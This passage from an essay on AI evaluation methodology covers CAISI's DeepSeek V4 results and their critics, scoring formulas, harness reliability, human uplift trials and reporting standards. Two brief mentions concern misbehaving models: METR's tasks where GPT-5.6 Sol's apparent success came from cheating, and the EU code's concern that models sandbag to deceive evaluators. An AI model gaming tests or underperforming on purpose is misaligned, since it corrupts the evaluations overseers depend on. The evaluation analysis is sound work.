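| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, held out) | No score | 63% | 46% |

On the first six benchmarks, V4 averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%. On the last three, V4 averages 40.7% and Opus 4.6 averages 56.3%. DeepSeek's report included none of those three, so the two sides can disagree about V4 even if both reported their scores accurately.

The table gives some reason to doubt that V4 did well on the public tests mainly because their questions leaked into its training data. GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model, has almost the same pattern. It is within 6 points of Opus on all six of the first benchmarks and trails by 14 and 19 points on the security and porting tasks. The security tasks could have leaked too, since they come from a public teaching platform. A simpler explanation is that several of the public tests are now too easy to separate these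 models. All three score at least 87% on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics contests.

### Criticism of the eight-month gap

CAISI combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. In CAISI's version:

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(model's ability − task's difficulty))

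On CAISI's scale, each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the best model tested, scored 1260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI calculated the eight-month figure by comparing the trend lines of American and Chinese models on this scale.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, point out that three benchmarks explain most of V4's low rating. CAISI's weighting increases their influence, because CAISI gives its five domains equal weight and divides each domain's weight equally among its benchmarks. For the nine benchmarks in the table, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 get 20% each because they are alone in their domains, and PortBench gets 10%. These three benchmarks therefore have half the weight, though they are a third of the benchmarks,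 and ARC-AGI-2 counts as much as the three mathematics contests combined. CAISI also ran V4 on only some of the security tasks and estimated the rest of that score.

Brand and Lambert also object to the harness. CAISI ran every model's agent tasks in the same simple agent with a fixed token budget, while developers train their models to work in fuller harnesses such as Claude Code. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for similar reasons. The scores are therefore poor estimates of what each model can do, but they exaggerate the gap between V4 and its American rivals only if the simple set-up lowers V4's scores more than theirs. The set-up could also understate the gap. Newer models gained more from larger token budgets in AISI's cyber tests, so CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens may hide part of GPT-5.5's lead.

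The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* adds that CAISI, as a US agency, probably has its own political agenda. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 did well. It still chose the benchmarks, however, and nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench while the tasks are private. Keeping them private protects against leaks, but readers then have to trust the government's score much as they would a developer's.

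Later tests of another Chinese model make it less likely that the security result was an accident of one benchmark. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes two tests that CAISI and AISI jointly ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. On 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the American models 28.5. Kimi K3 was well behind on both tasks, although they are quite different. The tests still share some sources of error, because the same two institutes chose and ran both.

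DeepSeek has also paid for an outside evaluation of a newer version of V4. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, DeepSeek couldn't review or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that didn't depend on the results. METR had weaker publication rights in its tests of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek still chose the evaluator, whereas CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's money or consent to run its tests.

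### Why several methods are better than one

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske explained the reasoning behind triangulation in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Every test score reflects both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method it uses. A researcher who measures one trait with one method can't tell how much each contributes to the score, so Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods each and comparing the correlations.

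For AI models, the traits could be coding and chemistry, and the methods could be multiple-choice questions and long tasks using tools. The invented correlations below are between models' scores on pairs of tests.

| Pair of tests | If scores mostly reflect ability | If scores mostly reflect method |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different methods | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Different abilities, same method | 0.4 | 0.8 |
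| Different abilities, different methods | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the second column, a model that does well on multiple-choice coding questions also does well on multiple-choice chemistry, but its coding score is weak evidence of whether it can write software. More multiple-choice questions would not reveal the problem. Better AI models tend to be better at most things, which can raise all the correlations and make the comparison less clear when this check is used on AI.

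A formula shows how much several methods can help. Suppose each method's score equals the true ability plus a bias b that all the methods share, plus an error of its own. The methods' own errors are independent, average zero and have standard deviation s. Averaging k methods leaves the shared bias unchanged and divides the variance of the rest by k:

mean squared error = b² + s²/k

The typical error is the square root of this. With a shared bias of 5 points and a spread of 8 points between methods, it falls as follows.

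| Number of methods | Mean squared error | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 57 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 41 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 29 | 5.4 |
| No limit | 25 | 5.0 |

Going from one method to four removes 3 points of error, and adding more methods after that can remove at most another 1.4. To get below 5 points, the evaluator needs a method that doesn't share the others' bias. If every harness so far has used a small token budget, for instance, one run with a large budget is more useful than ten more harnesses with the same small budget.

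The formula counts only methods with separate errors, so two sources that rely on one developer's figure count as one. Suppose an evaluator averages three scores, two of which repeat the same announcement. She may expect a typical error of 6.8 points, the value for three independent methods. The typical error is actually 7.8 points, slightly worse than the 7.5 she would get by dropping the duplicate, because the repeated figure has two-thirds of the weight.

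### Estimates that overlap

It is hard to count the independent sources among published estimates of how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the best American ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran most of the benchmarks themselves for *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, which measured how long an open model took to overtake a leading closed one. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a recent one by Epoch AI.

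| Source (2026) | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | Nine benchmarks, two of them held out | 8 months |
| Brand and Lambert, May | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 to 7 months since early 2025 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August | Four agent benchmarks | 4.8 months to overtake Claude Opus 4.5, 6 months for GPT-5.2 |
| The Straits Times, October | LiveBench, a general benchmark | 3% of the score |
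| Tom's Hardware, November | Epoch AI's comparison of GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The list is less varied than it looks. Two of the five estimates come from Epoch AI, and Florian Brand, who wrote most of the criticism of CAISI, also helped Cloutier and colleagues choose and implement their benchmarks. The estimates also measure different gaps, since some compare open models with closed ones and others compare countries. Converting the 3% into months would require knowing how fast the top score on LiveBench is rising. The leader already scores 83.4 on that benchmark, which may leave little room for a large gap.

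The measured gap can also change when an index revises its method. In May, The Decoder cited Artificial Analysis's index as evidence of a steady gap. Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis revised its methodology in the autumn, and that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it added.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Like CAISI's rating, it uses a form of item response theory, but it works with whole benchmarks rather than individual tasks. It estimates both the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale gives GPT-5 a value of 150. Epoch AI's latest list uses 59 benchmarks to rate 264 models and leaves out models with fewer than four scores.

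Epoch AI first puts the benchmarks on a common scale, on which 0 is the score from guessing and 1 is the highest possible score:

rescaled score = (score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score)

On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, a score of 85% becomes 80% after correcting for guessing. The old version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers, so Epoch AI treats 57% as the highest possible score. A score of 29% then becomes 51%. This correction assumes that models got no credit on the faulty problems, and it raises their scores too much if they sometimes did.

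When a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different levels of reasoning effort or different hosting companies, the index uses the highest, which suits its purpose of capturing the upper end of each model's ability. This also gives a small advantage to models that people have tested under more settings, because the more scores a model has, the more luck tends to raise the highest one.

The scores come from three kinds of source.

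| Source of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tests | 13 | FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified |
| Other organisations' leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-2, METR's time horizons, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, Cybench |

Nearly a quarter of the benchmarks therefore depend on developers' own figures. Most of these are older tests that became too easy for leading models years ago, so they probably affect the ratings of models from 2023 and 2024 more than those of current ones. Errors in the developers' figures could still change the slope of the long-term trend by shifting its starting point. Cybench, a set of security exercises, is an exception because its subject still matters for risk assessments. Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond were close to independent ones, as the section on o3 described, but nobody has run the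 same comparison for all 14 benchmarks.

The 59 benchmarks are also far from independent methods. Many use similar simple harnesses, and training on public test items may raise a model's scores on several benchmarks at once. The index already contains METR's time horizons, so an analyst who cites both as evidence of the same trend counts METR's result twice.

### More tasks or more harnesses

An evaluator with a limited budget has to decide which part of the error to spend it on. Hardy and colleagues address this in their October 2026 study of agent leaderboards by splitting the variation in results among models, tasks, harnesses and their interactions. If every model takes the same tasks in the same harnesses, the reliability of the ranking is:

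reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. T measures how much the models' relative strength changes from task to task, H measures how much it changes from harness to harness, and R measures the remaining variation. The test has t tasks and h harnesses. Effects that are the same for every model don't appear in the formula because they can't change the models' ranking.

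Adding tasks reduces T and R but doesn't change H. The table uses invented variances of M = 1, T = 2 and R = 3.3, and covers both a strong and a weak interaction between model and harness.

| Design | Runs per model | Reliability if H = 0.5 | Reliability if H = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 harness | 100 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 50 tasks, 2 harnesses | 100 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 20 tasks, 5 harnesses | 100 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
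| 10,000 tasks, 1 harness | 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

When the interaction is strong, 20 tasks in five harnesses give a better ranking than 10,000 tasks in one, with a hundredth as many runs. When it is weak, spreading the runs across harnesses makes the ranking slightly worse. For a fixed number of runs N, the formula implies that the best number of harnesses is about √(N × H/T), which is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second. The formula ignores the work of setting up each harness, which is a reason to use somewhat fewer.

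The reliability that a benchmark can reach by adding tasks varies widely. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 web-browsing tasks, an infinite supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Of the nine main benchmarks, only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode could exceed 0.75 by adding tasks alone. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how similarly two harnesses would rank the same models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and get values from 0.15 to 0.85 depending on the benchmark.

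They advise evaluators to estimate the benefit of extra tasks before writing any, and to add harnesses when differences between tasks aren't the main source of uncertainty. The advice is sound but hard to follow with existing data. Each benchmark in their main dataset has only two or three harnesses, so the estimates are very rough. The 95% interval for the lowest value above runs from 0.004 to 0.577. An evaluator who has tried two harnesses has little idea how large H is, and might reasonably add a third just to estimate it better.

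Using different benchmarks helps in the same way as using different harnesses when rankings are meant to hold across many kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks from each would reach 0.71 and cost roughly $8,000, compared with $47,000 for the full set. Their adjusted rankings also matched four benchmarks outside the study better than plain averages did, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. However, three of those four comparisons included only six or seven models.

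### When to average and when to take the best

Averaging scores over harnesses makes sense for judging which model is better in general. The average estimates how a model would do in a typical harness, and no model gains from a single favourable choice of harness.

Averaging makes much less sense for estimating the most a model can do. GPT-4 Turbo's buffer-overflow scores were 0.02 without Naptime and 0.71 with it, for an average of 0.37. An attacker would use the better harness, so the average understates what the model could do for them. Elicitation failures push scores down, so they act like the shared bias b in the formula, and averaging can't remove them.

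The best score is inflated by luck and by any faults that make a test too easy. As with the choice of a prompt, the evaluator can remove the luck by reporting the chosen harness's score on held-out tasks. She also has to remove false successes before picking the best score. If METR had not done so, it would have reported a horizon of over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, a figure that counts cheating as success.

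The best result over many attempts also differs from what a user can expect from a single attempt. In the joint CAISI and AISI test, Kimi K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. That success shows that the model can do it, but the estimated chance of success on a single attempt is 10%, which is very uncertain because it is based on only ten attempts.

### Trials on people

All these methods test a model on its own. A trial with human participants measures what people achieve with and without the model, so the trial's errors are unlikely to match those of a benchmark.

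METR ran such a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%. Models of the same generation did well on coding benchmarks.

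In February 2026, METR published early results from a follow-up trial. METR estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the trial's method likely caused it to understate the benefit.

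The second example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. It randomly assigned 153 people to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

These percentages fit 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the groups differed by one success. The difference of −1.4 points has a standard error of about 3.8 points and a 95% interval from roughly −9 to +6. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, we can't rule out that AI almost doubles it. The results show no sign of a large benefit from the models of mid-2025, and they don't show whether later models help more.

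When a benchmark and a trial disagree, neither is necessarily wrong. They may measure different constructs, the term psychologists use for the underlying qualities that tests are meant to capture. A model can answer questions about a laboratory method correctly while a novice using the model asks the wrong question, misreads the answer or lacks the manual skill to carry out the method. In METR's trial, the developers already knew their projects well, which left the AI less to add, and they had to produce code that maintainers would accept rather than code that passed a set of tests.

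The same split appears in everyday use. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite benchmark. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

When a benchmark and a trial with novices disagree, an evaluator can test whether they measure different things by changing one thing at a time. She could give the model the novices' questions directly and have experts grade the answers. If the answers are good, the novices have trouble using them, and both results can be right. If the answers are bad, the benchmark's questions were probably a poor sample of what novices need to know. Averaging the two results would hide which explanation is correct. A regulator worried about misuse by amateurs should give more weight to the trial.

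### What published studies leave out

Combining results from different studies requires knowing how each was done, and most academic papers don't include enough detail. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models. Of the 112,303 they found, they kept 18,574 that evaluate a model, in fields such as medicine, law and education.

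| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Full texts that state when the evaluation took place | 18.4% |
| Full texts on reasoning models that state whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| Abstracts on reasoning models that state whether reasoning was on | 2.2% |
| Abstracts that draw conclusions about "AI" in general | 52.5% |

A clinician who reads that "AI" fails at diagnosis may not learn that the study tested a small model with reasoning switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor use the term "publication elicitation gap" for the difference between the systems a paper tested and the ones a reader will have in mind. They split it into three parts: the age of the model, the choice of a cheaper model when the same company had a better one, and settings that the paper doesn't report.

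The audit measures the first two on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But the evaluation dates for most papers are estimates. Among the 746 papers that state the date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because more careful researchers both report the date and test newer models, or because the estimated dates are too late. With most dates missing, the audit is much better evidence that a gap exists than of its size.

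Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small losses multiply. If nine settings each retain 95% of a model's ability, 63% remains, and at 90% each, 39% remains. Their example based on published scores leaves 12%, but that figure shouldn't be used as a measurement because, as they acknowledge, several of the steps change the model as well as the setting. The harness step, for instance, also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The audit also doesn't show that any paper's conclusion would change with a better model, since nobody reran the studies.

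The proposed remedy is VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist for studies that test an existing model on a practical task. Medical journals already have reporting standards for clinical trials and prediction models, but these don't cover such studies. The checklist focuses on the model's configuration, which in the audit includes the reasoning mode, tools, harness, temperature and prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce the checklist, and they want funders to require it as a condition of grants and to pay for access to better models.

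CAISI's report on V4 is a useful comparison, because it gives most of these details in a few paragraphs.

| Detail | What CAISI reports for V4 |
|---|---|
| Date | April 2026 |
| Model and reasoning effort | V4 Pro at maximum effort |
| Harness for agent tasks | The standard agent in Inspect, a public evaluation toolkit |
| Token budget | 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified |
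| Temperature | DeepSeek's recommended value, without the number |
| Prompts | DeepSeek's recommended system prompt, without the wording of the tasks |

These details allowed critics to identify the simple harness and the partly estimated security score as possible causes of the gap. A checklist lets readers judge which way a harness is likely to bias the results, though it can't make the harness good.

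### What official guidance asks for

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes beyond disclosure. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test for serious risks with state-of-the-art elicitation. They must minimise the risk that they under-elicit the model or that it deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The elicitation should also match both what realistic misusers could manage and the tools and harness that the company expects people to use.

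This is a request for the highest score the company can get, so averaging results over several mediocre harnesses would not meet it. Compliance is hard to check because the "state of the art" changes with every new harness, and the developer may be the only one who knows which techniques work best on its model. A regulator could ask for the score under each method the company tried, which would show whether better elicitation was still raising the result when testing stopped.

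NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks is voluntary and covers a wider range of uses. Evaluators who follow it define the purpose of a test before choosing benchmarks and settings, quantify the uncertainty, and report enough detail for others to interpret the result. A purchaser comparing products would then use the same harness for every model, while an agency looking for dangerous abilities would keep improving the harness. Both could run PortBench properly and still report different scores for the same model.
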